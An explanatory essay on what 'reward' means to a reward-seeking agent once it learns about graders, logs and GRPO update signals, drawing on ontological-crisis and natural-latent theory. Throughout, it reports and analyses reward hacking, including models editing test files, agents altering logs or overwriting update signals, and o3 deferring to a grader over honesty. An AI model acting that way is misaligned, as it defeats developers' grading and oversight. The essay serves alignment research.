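# Does an Agent Reflecting on Its Own Training Have One Answer About What "Reward" Meant?

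## An agent that wants reward and learns how its reward is produced

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour. After the agent acts, some procedure assigns a number, the reward, to what it did. A training program then uses the reward to change the agent so that the kinds of behaviour that scored well become more likely. Developers have trained game-playing programs this way, and they now also train language models this way to solve mathematical problems and write code.

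An agent trained this way might come to want reward, much as a person wants money or praise, before it knows anything about how its training works. Suppose it later learns that a grader inspects its work, that a file holds the result, and that a calculation on the file's contents changes the agent itself. Several of these things fit what it used to think of as "reward", and it has to decide which of them, if any, it wanted. The question is whether reflection would lead such an agent to one answer, or whether the answer would depend on its training and how it reflects.

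Researchers dispute whether training produces agents that want reward at all. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward merely strengthens the computations that led to it. On this view, an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin comes to care about rubbish and bins and has no particular interest in the reward number. By 2025 he thought reward-seeking was more likely than before, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he still did not expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking spontaneously. The problem therefore concerns only agents that do want reward, however rare they prove to be.

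This condition is relevant to real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will score highly. They find a good deal of this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. Their definition is wider than the one needed here, which covers only agents that want reward for its own sake. Theirs also includes a model that seeks high scores only to avoid being modified.

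### From a score to a change in the agent

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a language model's reward is produced. The model writes sixteen answers to each question. If the question is a programming problem, a compiler can run each answer against a fixed suite of test cases, and the outcome is turned into a number. The reward is the sum of that number and a second, equally weighted number for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

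That sum does not go straight into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first compares the sixteen answers with each other and computes an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

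A program's advantage can differ widely from its score. Suppose a correct program scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, ignoring formatting. If four of the sixteen programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.73. If twelve pass, a passing program still scores 1, but its advantage falls to about 0.58. If all sixteen pass, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group yields no learning signal. The same happens when all sixteen fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that variation in rewards within the group drives the update, so uniform scores contribute almost nothing, however many answers were wrong.

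Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, express GRPO and many other algorithms in one form, in which a "gradient coefficient" sets whether training makes each piece of text more or less likely, and how strongly. Some algorithms compute this coefficient by taking the score and subtracting a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, while others use a relative measure like the advantage. In every case training changes the agent through the coefficient, and the score is one of the inputs used to compute it.

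### The coding agent and four things it might have wanted

For example, the designers of a coding agent might want it to write programs that do what users need. A grader, such as a test suite or another model that reads the code, judges each program. A logging routine records the judgement as a number. The training program computes a further quantity from that number and uses it to change the agent's weights. Early in training, the agent has only a crude idea of this process, namely that there are tasks and that something good follows when a task goes well. It wants that good thing, which it calls "reward".

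"Reward" could have meant any of four things in the real process. Intended success is the agent doing the task as the designers wanted. The verdict is the grader's judgement that the agent did it well. The recorded score is the number that the logging routine saves afterwards. The update signal is the quantity, such as the advantage, that changes the weights.

Alex Meinke, who supervised the Apollo study, draws a similar distinction in an online comment. He says a model might think of reward as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. Those are roughly the verdict, the update signal and the recorded score. He adds that his notion of a reward-seeker is neutral among them. A model that measures as highly reward-seeking could therefore be pursuing any of the three, and the measurement would not distinguish among them.

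Ordinary training does not show which of the four the agent wants either. A correct program earns a pass, the pass is logged as a 1, and the 1 leads to an update that makes the program more likely. Whichever of these the agent wanted, it would do best by writing a correct program, so its code would be the same. Højmark and colleagues make this point about two of the cases, noting that a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Agents that want the pass, the 1 or the update should match even more closely, because graders make mistakes fairly often and routines that copy a number into a file rarely do.

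The four "agree" here only in the sense that pursuing one never works against pursuing another. They can still differ in size, as the update signal and the score do. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one attempt's advantage grows when the others fail. An agent that wanted a large update signal for its present attempt would therefore benefit if the other fifteen went badly. But the attempts run separately and cannot interfere with one another, so the agent's best plan is still to write a program that works.

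We can distinguish the candidates only when something goes wrong, or at least when something unusual happens. The table gives some cases. All but the last assume that the other attempts in the group had mixed results.

| Case | Intended success | Verdict | Recorded score | Update signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, sound tests | yes | pass | 1 | positive |
| Incorrect program, sound tests | no | fail | 0 | negative |
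| Incorrect program, tests too weak to catch it | no | pass | 1 | positive |
| Correct program, a faulty test rejects it | yes | fail | 0 | negative |
| Incorrect program, agent alters the log | no | fail | 1 | positive |
| Incorrect program, agent overwrites the update signal | no | fail | 0 | positive |
| Correct program, all sixteen attempts correct | yes | pass | 1 | zero |

Mistaken graders are the most common of these, and there is some evidence of what models do when a grader rewards something other than what was intended. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4. This hand-picked example separates intended success from the later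 links in the chain, but it doesn't separate those links from each other, because the model would have returned 4 whether it cared about the judgement, the number or the effect on its weights.

The other meanings of "reward" separate when an agent interferes with the reward process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward that would encourage the intended task from the reward the agent observes, and describes two ways an agent can make them differ. It can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that reaches that program. A coding agent that secretly gives the grader somebody else's program is tampering with the information, and the verdict it gets is real but applies to the wrong program. An agent that rewrites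 the tests is tampering with the reward function. Højmark and colleagues report that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks graded only by unit tests, and that both learned to edit the test files.

The candidates themselves are also somewhat ambiguous. Once the agent has replaced the tests, "the verdict" could mean whatever the new tests output or what the old ones would have found. A fuller list would treat these as two candidates and could split the other three in similar ways, but four are enough to raise the problem.

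Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an agent that wants the quantity the training algorithm uses as reward. If this agent found a bug that let it overwrite that quantity, it would do so even if its program failed the tests and the log showed a low score. An agent that wanted favourable verdicts would have no reason to do this. But before either agent knew about logs and training algorithms, the two might have behaved identically.

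### Ontology, reflection and consistency

The coding agent's ontology, the set of objects and states it uses to model the world, has changed. It used to contain tasks that go well or badly, and it now contains tests, files and weight updates. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) observed that when an agent replaces its ontology, a goal that refers to the states or entities of the old one may have no definite meaning in the new one. He called this an ontological crisis, argued that the agent must resolve it before it can plan, and suggested some ways to translate the goal.

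The coding agent's old goal has four counterparts in the new ontology, and each has some claim to be the thing it wanted. Rescue, which means carrying a goal over by finding what its old object consists of in the new ontology, therefore yields too many candidates. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a case with the opposite problem, in which an agent in everyday use, outside training, may find that nothing in its model of the world corresponds to a reward for what it is now doing. Redwood Research concedes that what a reward-seeker does then is ambiguous. Meinke suggests that it might ask what a good grader would reward here if there were one, and such an agent might behave perfectly well.

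An agent reflects when it examines and revises its own goals and concepts. It can check whether its goals conflict, work out what a goal implies in unfamiliar cases, or ask whether changing a goal would be an improvement. How it does this depends partly on its meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to revise them. A person who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a meta-preference, as does an agent that would rather keep its goals simple than close to what they were.

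An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining its goals, it does not want to change them. Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, which his current values oppose. For the same reason, a machine that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it want something else, and so would agents with many other goals. Agents with conflicting goals can therefore all be reflectively consistent, whether or not their goals are good.

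Reflective stability is a related property that is stricter than consistency. The LessWrong entry *reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent content with any outcome that is good enough. A satisficer is consistent because it approves of building another satisficer. But it may not be stable, because it may equally approve of building a maximiser, an agent that always goes for the best outcome, since those results would also be good enough.

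A coding agent that clearly wants verdicts would not turn itself into one that wants log entries, because it would expect its later self to falsify the log and neglect the grader. An agent that clearly wanted log entries would likewise refuse the reverse change. Each of the four candidate goals can survive examination once the agent has it in a definite form. The agent in the crisis does not yet have any of them in that form, so it cannot use Gandhi's reasoning, which requires a definite goal to protect.

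### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who remarks that the coding agent "has no answer" about what it wanted could mean several things.

They might mean that the agent does not know what "reward" meant. Perhaps its training included a few hundred tasks on which a buggy grader failed good programs, and these left it firmly inclined to write whatever the grader would pass. In that case there is an answer: "reward" meant the grader's verdict. The evidence is in the training logs and the agent's own weights, and an agent that has looked at neither could learn the answer by examining them.

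A different claim is that the answer is underdetermined, meaning that the available facts and standards fit more than one answer equally well. If the four candidates agreed on every task the agent ever saw, its history supports all four equally, and rereading that history won't help the agent choose between them. Underdetermination depends on what is available, so a new way of reading the agent's internal representations might break the tie. An additional standard, such as a preference for the simplest hypothesis, might also break it, but that raises the question of why the agent should accept that standard.

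Indeterminacy is stronger, and means that there is no fact to know. A small child has only visited her grandmother in one place, which she calls "Grandma's house". Then the grandmother moves. Did the phrase mean that building, or wherever Grandma lives? Possibly nothing in the child's head or in what she had said settled this, in which case even a perfect brain scan before the move would not have answered the question. If "reward" was indeterminate in this way, a complete account of the agent's weights, training and surroundings would not settle what it meant. The agent could still choose a meaning, but it would be wrong to think it had discovered one.

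The remaining claim is that reflection may be path dependent, meaning that every careful course of reflection reaches a definite answer, but the answer depends on the route. The opposite is convergence, in which reflection reaches the same answer from different starting points or by different routes.

If there is no fact about what "reward" meant, then no evidence can reveal it, and the agent does not know it either. The converse does not hold. The agent may not know what "reward" meant even when there is excellent evidence, because nobody has examined it. There may also be a fact about what "reward" meant that the evidence cannot settle.

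Whether reflection is path-dependent is a separate question from whether there is a fact about what the agent originally wanted. Two courses of reflection can end in different places even when there is such a fact, because one of them went wrong. Agents can also converge without there being such a fact, because they share a bias. If a thousand agents all favoured whatever is easiest to measure, they might all settle on the recorded score, and their agreement would be evidence about that bias. So we could learn from convergence what such agents will come to want, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to live with them, but we would need a further argument to show that they had correctly identified what they wanted before.

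### Two ways of depending on the path

"Path" can mean either the training that produced the agent or the order in which the finished agent thinks things through.

Agents with different training histories start reflecting from different places, and Højmark and colleagues offer evidence of this. They trained copies of a model on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, others describing the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding job that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model became far more responsive to the grader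 during training. This evidence comes from a single training run, and it concerns how much a model defers to its grader rather than what the model takes reward to be. Still, it would be surprising if training changed the model's deference this much without also changing its idea of reward.

A single agent with one set of facts to learn can reach different outcomes depending on which fact it learns first. A toy example shows how this can happen without any error or contradiction. Suppose the coding agent starts with a goal that lumps all four candidates together, and it follows a conservative rule: whenever a discovery splits the goal in two, it keeps the part that preserves more of the old goal.

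Suppose the agent first learns that graders make mistakes. This separates intended success from the other three, and the agent keeps those three. Next it learns that someone can alter the log, which separates the verdict from the recorded score and the update signal, and it keeps those two. Finally it learns that the update signal differs from the score. The rule doesn't resolve an even split, but the agent is now certain to end with either the recorded score or the update signal.

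If the agent learns the same facts in reverse order, it first learns that the update signal differs from the score, so it drops the update signal and keeps the rest. It then learns that someone can alter the log, so it drops the recorded score. Last, it learns that graders make mistakes, and it has to choose between intended success and the verdict. Neither outcome was possible in the original order, even though the agent followed the same rule and ended up knowing the same facts. If it had learned all three facts at once, it would have faced four pieces of equal size, and the rule would have given no guidance.

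With a different rule, the order of reflection would not matter. An agent that always kept the part closer to what its designers wanted would end with intended success in any order, and one that always kept the part closer to the change in its weights would end with the update signal. Agents with different rules can therefore reach different answers even when order affects neither of them. These rules are meta-preferences. If the agent got them from training, then its training history determines both the goal it starts with and whether the order of reflection will matter.

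## Translating a goal from an old world model to a new one

If an agent's old and new models of the world already showed which new thing corresponds to the old one, it would need no rule for choosing among the candidates. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as such, and it must work out what its goal now requires. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* compares this to losing faith in God, after which goals that came from the old view of life may no longer make sense.

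De Blanc proposes comparing the old and new world models only by how they work, ignoring the names of their parts, and using the best match between them to translate the goal.

### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite list of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state (a column) to each state (a row). An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same actions and observations, because these belong to the agent's body, not its theory of the world.

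The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each old state a number for how good it is. To translate the goal, we need a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, sending a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new utility function is the old one composed with φ:

new utility of s = Σ φ(r | s) × old utility of r, summed over the old states r

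A new state is therefore worth the average of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling their states makes no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so. He expects the near-match condition to matter in practice, since two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore resemble each other.

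To measure how well φ does this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. For example, we can translate a state from the new model into the old one with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations.

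The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log (p(i) / q(i)), summed over the outcomes i

This is zero when the two distributions are equal. If p puts all its probability on one outcome, the divergence is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that q gives that outcome. With natural logarithms, that comes to 0.34 for a probability of 0.715 and 1.31 for a probability of 0.27, and it is infinite for a probability of zero. The divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise

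Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula in the paper has an error in its two observation terms, which multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The terms above instead follow de Blanc's description in words.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. With the squares numbered from the left, the old matrices are:

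```
T₀ (left)      T₀ (right)     A₀
1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1
```

The second column of the "right" matrix has its 1 in the third row because a step right from square 2 leads to square 3. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more inner square.

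De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, a method that starts from random values and makes small improvements until no small change helps. It found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves but that may be worse than some quite different solution. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
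| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle square splits almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's utilities become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so it still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows, at a stretch, that it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought.

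Other goals carry over less cleanly. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on old square 2, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, those two descriptions fit different squares. The agent's utilities become (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so it goes to new square 2 if it can and values the middle square about half as much. A goal of standing on old square 3 becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). An agent that liked old square 2 exactly as much as it disliked old square 3 would be almost indifferent to the middle square. But an agent that only wanted to stay away from the ends would value the middle square almost as much as new squares 2 and 4, because 0.503 and 0.496 add up to nearly 1.

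In De Blanc's figures, translating an end square into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the new model's middle square comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time. His observation that the round trip nearly recovers the original state is therefore not true of every state.

The value of one half for the middle square depends heavily on how we measure closeness. A reader replying to jimrandomh's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), a forum post about the paper, asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, since it isn't symmetric. De Blanc's version gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so the best maps spread their probability across several outcomes. Reversing the divergence would make the penalty infinite for assigning any probability to something that doesn't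 happen. In the corridor, four squares cannot exactly reproduce the behaviour of five, so every pair of maps would then score infinity.

Suppose we instead measure the match by adding up the probabilities that the translated predictions are wrong. We match old squares 2 and 3 with new squares 2 and 4, and let λ be the share of the new middle square that φ assigns to old square 2. The prediction for a step right from the middle square is then wrong with probability 1 − λ, and the prediction for a step left is wrong with probability λ. These add up to 1 whatever λ is, and λ also cancels when the new model simulates the old one. Every λ therefore gives an equally good match, so the agent that wanted old square 2 could value the middle square at anything from 0 to 1. The agent that wanted the right end would still go there.

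The local optima are another source of variation. An agent that ran the search once would adopt whichever optimum its random start led to. More runs would help, but de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. An agent with a realistic world model might have to settle for the first decent match it found.

### Reward when nothing reports it

De Blanc does not apply his method to reward. The following application to a simplified coding agent is an extension of his work.

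The old model has two states, rewarded and unrewarded, and two actions, working and slacking. Working always leads to the rewarded state and slacking always leads to the unrewarded one. The agent's observations are the same in both states because it has no sensor that detects reward. It wants to be rewarded, so its utilities are (1, 0).

Then the agent learns about graders and logs. Its new model has four states, one for each combination of verdict and recorded score. From every state, working leads to approval and a high score, and slacking leads to disapproval and a low score. The agent knows that states where the verdict and score disagree are possible, perhaps because it has read about a logging bug, but none of its actions would produce one.

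| New state | Action that leads to it | Probability of mapping to "rewarded" |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, high score | working | 1 |
| Approved, low score | none | p |
| Disapproved, high score | none | q |
| Disapproved, low score | slacking | 0 |

A perfect match requires the 1 and the 0 in this table, but p and q make no difference. Whatever their values, a mixed state translates into the old model as either "rewarded" or "unrewarded". From either one, working leads to "rewarded", which translates back to approval and a high score, as the new model predicts. Slacking also matches the new model's prediction. In the other direction, every action in the new model leads to one of the two unmixed states, so p and q never enter the calculation. The observations match because they are always the same.

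The criterion therefore reaches zero, its best possible value, for every p and q between 0 and 1, whereas the corridor maps leave a total divergence of about 6.9. So a perfect match between two models can leave a goal less determined than a poor match does.

The agent's translated utilities are (1, p, q, 0). If p is 1 and q is 0, it wants the verdict. If p is 0 and q is 1, it wants the recorded score. If both are 0, it wants the two together, and if both are 1, either will do. These goals differ only in the mixed states, where the agent gets one without the other. Nothing in a hill-climbing search would favor any of these goals, so its random start and random steps would determine the result.

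Changing the criterion would not solve this if the method still ignored labels. In the new model, the same actions lead from both mixed states to the same places, and no action leads to either. Swapping their labels therefore leaves the model unchanged, so a method that ignores labels and returns a single answer has to set p equal to q. It could produce an agent that wants the verdict and the score together, or one that counts each mixed state as half a reward, but it could never produce one that wants the verdict rather than the score. If an agent in this position comes to want one rather than the other, something besides the structure of its models must be the cause.

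In reality the verdict and the score are not quite symmetrical, because the verdict comes first and causes the score. A richer model would include this, and a method that ignored labels could then treat the two differently. But the old model has nothing between working and being rewarded, so it contains nothing that corresponds to this difference. The problem also grows with the number of candidates. If each of the four in the running example is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations. Ordinary training settles the two in which all four agree, leaving fourteen open.

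The blog post *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) claims that a model's predictive accuracy does not determine which of its structures a goal refers to. The mixed states are a small example of this.

### A sensor, and a new action

The result changes if the agent has a sensor. Suppose a light on its screen has always come on when it was rewarded, and the agent now learns that the recorded score controls the light. In the old model, the light is on in the rewarded state and off in the unrewarded one. In the new model, it is on in both states with a high score. φ predicts the light correctly only if it sends "disapproved, high score" to "rewarded" and "approved, low score" to "unrewarded". So p is 0 and q is 1, and the agent's goal becomes the recorded score. If the verdict had controlled the light, the goal would have become the verdict.

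The light does not have to be reliable. If it came on 51% of the time in the rewarded state and 49% of the time in the other, an exact match would still require the same p and q, though other values would match almost as well.

This answer may be wrong, because the agent may have cared about whatever the light was a sign of, and it could have been mistaken about what that was. The method cannot account for this because it describes an old state only by where actions lead from it and what the agent observes there.

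Suppose we remove the light again and add an action, editing the log, which in the new model leads to disapproval and a high score. Both models must have the same actions, so the old model must also contain a prediction about editing the log. If the old agent knew nothing about logs, it may have expected no reward for editing one, as for any other way of not working. The best φ then sets q to 0, so an altered log does not count as reward. If the old agent had expected a reward, q would be 1. Either way, p is still undetermined. The value of q depends on a guess the agent made before it knew what a log was, which seems a poor basis for deciding what it wanted.

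### Avoiding the crisis

An agent could avoid this problem by never giving up its old ontology. For example, the designers of a Bayesian agent might state its goal and every hypothesis it can consider in the same terms. The agent starts with a prior, an initial probability for each hypothesis, and evidence changes only those probabilities. When something surprises it, it either becomes more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, finds an explanation in the old terms. In the longer corridor, an agent committed to four squares might conclude that steps sometimes fail. Its utility function still applies to its own model, but perhaps not to the things its designers had in mind.

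This avoids an ontological crisis but leaves open what the coding agent should want. If "rewarded" is a basic state in its ontology, an altered log leads to that state under some hypotheses but not others. None of the agent's observations show whether it was rewarded, so no evidence can decide between these hypotheses, and the agent will keep acting on their prior probabilities.

Defining the goal in terms of percepts, the agent's own inputs, also avoids the crisis. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, which tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. This goal needs no translation because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same however much the agent changes its mind about what causes them. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those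 changes, which the agent may try to manipulate.

For the coding agent, this approach also introduces the input itself as a candidate for what "reward" meant. An agent that wants its light to be on would rewire the light and leave the recorded score low. An agent that translated its goal by de Blanc's method would want a high score and would treat the light only as evidence of one. If an agent has no reward channel, this kind of goal has nothing to refer to. Inputs can also change, because someone might replace the agent's sensors, and de Blanc leaves that case for others to work out.

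De Blanc's method also requires an explicit old model, and a trained network may not have one that anyone can read. Some agents learn only how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. In general, different world models can give the same estimates and the same best behaviour. But *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that under certain conditions on the agent's goals and reward functions, only one model of the world's dynamics fits the estimates. Its method recovers accurate models from agents trained on very few goals. Its hypothesis is that a sufficiently rich set of goals makes an agent's implicit model unique. If so, an agent whose only goal is reward could be a hard case, because several old models might fit what it learned and each might translate the goal differently.

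### Goals that splinter

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, studies how an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that made sense in the old model stop making sense in the new one. His examples include happiness and smiling, which usually occur together but could occur separately.

In *Technical model refinement formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments to which it applies, and a probability distribution over those environments. A new model refines an old one if there is a map q from some of its environments onto all of the old ones, and its predictions about those are at least as good. Armstrong expresses the agent's goal as a function R on the old environments. A refactoring of the goal is a function R\* on the new environments that gives the same value wherever the map applies:

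R\*(e) = R(q(e))

A refactoring is natural if it is simple or meets some similar standard. If the goal has no unique natural refactoring, it splinters in the move to the new model.

The coding agent's goal splinters by this definition. The two unmixed states map to the old states and the mixed ones map to nothing, so we can assign the mixed states any values and still have a refactoring. Simplicity rules out some refactorings, such as wanting both approval and a high score, which involves two features instead of one. But wanting only approval is as simple as wanting only a high score, so neither is the unique natural choice.

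Simplicity therefore favours wanting either the verdict or the score, but gives no reason to choose between them. A method based only on structure can't give either answer, because it treats structurally identical states alike. Which goals are simple also depends on the features in the agent's model. If the model had a single feature for "approved and correctly logged", wanting both together would be as simple as wanting either.

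The order of discovery matters here too, because an agent that learns in stages can miss that two translations are equally simple. If it learns about graders first, it will identify reward with approval, the only relevant feature its model has at that point. Learning about logs later doesn't make approval ambiguous. The agent could notice that a high score would have been an equally simple choice only by comparing its latest model with the one it had during training, not just with the one before.

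### Concepts with guaranteed counterparts

Some concepts are certain to have a counterpart in any adequate new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for the conditions that guarantee this. Their starting problem, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal parts. In practice, though, the concepts of different learners seem to converge a good deal. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

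They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models agree about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the relation between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent. Each latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. Alice's latent also satisfies *redundancy* if we can work out its value from either observable alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is at least approximately a natural latent. We can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can't learn anything more about one portion from the details of a distant one.

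Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy makes Alice's latent part of that shared information. It is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so he must be able to work out Alice's latent from either one alone.

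Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to provide similar guarantees about whole systems of concepts. *A summary of condensation* explains that the way a model divides into concepts often seems arbitrary and dependent on details such as the prior. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes conditions under which the concepts of two models should match one to one. One is that the concepts are well separated, meaning roughly that they bear on sufficiently different sets of observations. Without this separation, Eisenstat expects a weaker result, in which a small set of concepts from one model determines each concept in the other. For example, two people might summarise the same random walk by recording its position at different times. Their records won't correspond one to one, but a few entries from one will usually give a good estimate of any entry in the other.

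*Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories begin by assuming that agents agree about certain observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The coding agent's light would be such an instrument. Without it, nothing the agent observes distinguishes the verdict from the score, so these two concepts are about as badly separated as they could be.

We can apply Wentworth and Lorell's result by taking the verdict and the recorded score as the two observables. As long as they always match, what they have in common is a natural latent. Every later model that explains the relation between them must contain this latent, so in this sense the agent's old concept of reward carries over to those models.

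Now suppose that half of all verdicts are passes and that the score fails to match the verdict 1% of the time, equally often in each direction. Knowing one then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other, down from 1 bit. The theorem allows for small errors, so the verdict and the score are each approximately natural, and they are approximately equivalent to each other. But the agent's choice between them matters only in the 1% of cases where they differ. The error is also an average over the training cases, and an agent that can alter the log can make the rare mismatches as common as it likes.

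## Keeping a value after learning what its object is made of

Translating a goal into a new world model makes sense only if the agent should keep the goal. A coding agent that learned about graders and logs might conclude that reward never existed and that it has nothing left to want. Yudkowsky argues against this kind of conclusion in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X.

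He models the principle on a rule in science called "saving the phenomena". Heliocentric astronomy had to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set, because people had already seen it do so. Similarly, discoveries about what things are made of should leave our values as they were, unless some further consideration changes them.

Yudkowsky offers this principle as a norm, not a prediction. People who give up an old picture of the world may lose some of their values too, and that wouldn't refute him. So we can't use the principle to predict what a trained agent will do, because an agent will follow it only if its training or reasoning has inclined it to.

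### Heat, particles and a number in a file

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, much as people want their friends to be happy and not merely to look happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the kinetic energy of randomly moving particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other gives the members of the species no feeling of warmth. They could conclude that the universe contains no heat and that their sensations of warmth were illusions. Or they could accept that heat has always consisted of moving particles, and learn to feel about those particles as they used to feel about warmth.

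Yudkowsky argues that someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is combining two claims: the descriptive claim that physics has no basic ingredient called heat, and the normative claim that only basic ingredients can be valuable. Scientists have shown only the descriptive claim. Yudkowsky thinks it is silly to demand that the things we value be basic, since nobody had any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the categories our feelings attach to. Feeling nothing about the physical description of heat is also weak evidence that heat has no value, because emotions attach automatically to the mind's built-in picture of the world and not to a picture learned from physics. Someone who adjusts to the learned picture will still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

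Philosophers have argued about the same step in debates about personal identity. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, discusses Derek Parfit and Mark Johnston's dispute over teletransportation, in which one machine scans and destroys a body on Earth and another builds a replica on Mars with the same memories and intentions. A scanner carries these forward instead of a brain. Parfit argued "from below" that the difference between a brain and a scanner, considered on its own, doesn't seem to matter, so if being the same person depends on that difference, being the same person isn't what matters in survival. Johnston argued "from above" that being the same person does matter and requires the brain, so the brain matters too.

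Kowalczyk notes that we readily argue from above in other cases. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Some similar fibres have an insulating sheath, which C-fibres lack. The sheath seems trivial, but after this discovery we would think it important whether a firing fibre had one. Kowalczyk also notes that if arguments from below always worked, hardly anything would matter, because most of what we value rests on microscopic events that seem unimportant on their own. He doesn't claim that arguing from above always succeeds. Still, these points support Yudkowsky's default, because the moving particles that underlie what we value look like poor things to live for, just as a 1 in a log file does.

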